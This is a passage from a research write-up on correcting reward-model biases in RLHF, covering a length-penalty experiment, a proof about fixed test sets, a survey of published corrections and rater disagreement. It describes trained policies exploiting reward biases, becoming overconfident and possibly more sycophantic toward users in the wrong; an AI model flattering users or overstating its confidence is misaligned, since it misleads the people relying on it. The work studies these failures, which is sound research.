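They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a standard reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) in a response. They did four runs each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. Going from no penalty to the largest had these effects:

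| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had its intended effect, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. A developer who checked only those two results would have called it a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

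A length penalty probably has this effect by discouraging hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make a response longer, and reward models already tend to score them low. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery too, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

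The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, and the researchers set the size of the penalty by hand. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from too large a penalty. It is also unclear whether overconfidence caused the lower accuracy or just accompanied it.

### What a fixed test set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses, including accuracy and win rate, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a shifted bias, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

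A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose the learned reward is quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and only quality matters. A correction removes the length term exactly. If the features are normally distributed in the original model's responses and β is 1, removing that term lowers each feature's average after training by 0.5 times its covariance with length. The result depends on how length goes together with the other features in that model's writing:

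| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Bias substitution |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same test set, with the same uncorrected and corrected reward for each response. Only the language model being trained differs, so any calculation on the test set gives the same result in all four cases.

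Tests that compare only rankings miss changes in the reward's scale, which corrections often cause. Halving every reward, for example, leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

One published correction estimates how reward varies with response length and subtracts the trend. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, it gave the reward model FsfairX its best RewardBench score, 90.08%. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and among those responses, four of the five models now tended to score shorter ones higher. In three of those four, the new correlation was stronger than the original one. For one reward model, the correction also reduced the accuracy of picking the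 highest-scoring of several answers to school mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, including two where only Lamparth and colleagues' own tests showed the fall. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained policy but didn't check for a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure the trained policy's true reward.

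The remedy is to test the optimised policy's outputs. The developer trains briefly with the original reward and with the corrected one, or uses each to pick the best of several responses, and compares the results. The comparison should cover the true reward and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with two or more unrelated starting models, because a correction that works with one can fail with another.

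They prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since they define the outcomes by changes in the true reward and the listed features. In practice, somebody still has to measure the true reward on new responses, and a bias that isn't on the list can still grow unnoticed.

This argument applies however the developer estimated the correction. In the table above, the correction removed exactly the unwanted length term, as a perfect instrument would allow, and quality still fell in two of the four cases. In those cases, the reward for length had also been pushing the model toward better answers. A smaller β might restore the lost quality, but only if the developer noticed the drop. An instrumental estimate therefore needs the same test on the trained policy as any other estimate, and, as with automatic checkers, the test needs repeating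 as training continues.

### When there may be no preference to recover

Every correction so far assumes that ratings are an imperfect measure of some intended reward, which may be false for some tasks. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate the same responses to mental-health questions. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, so at most 30% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. Interviews traced consistent differences between the psychiatrists to incompatible clinical approaches.

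Averaging across raters would reduce the disagreement if it were noise. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the average of ten raters would have a reliability of about 0.71. But when raters apply different standards, the average may match no rater's standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note an earlier result that pooling such raters' preferences amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that can give counterintuitive rankings. An instrument can't help, because the difficulty is deciding what the outcome should measure.

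People's choices may also depend on how developers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes interfaces that make the preferences people express fit the algorithm's assumptions better, without changing their underlying reward function. This is a sensible way to reduce error if people have such a function. If they instead form their preferences while looking at the screen, different interfaces produce different preferences, and there is no correct one to recover.

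The objection is weak for factual questions, because raters' opinions don't change whether an answer is correct. It is much stronger for advice, tone and style, where developers also rely most on human ratings. In these areas, the reward error has no definite value to estimate until developers choose a standard, such as one clinical approach, and recruit raters who apply it.
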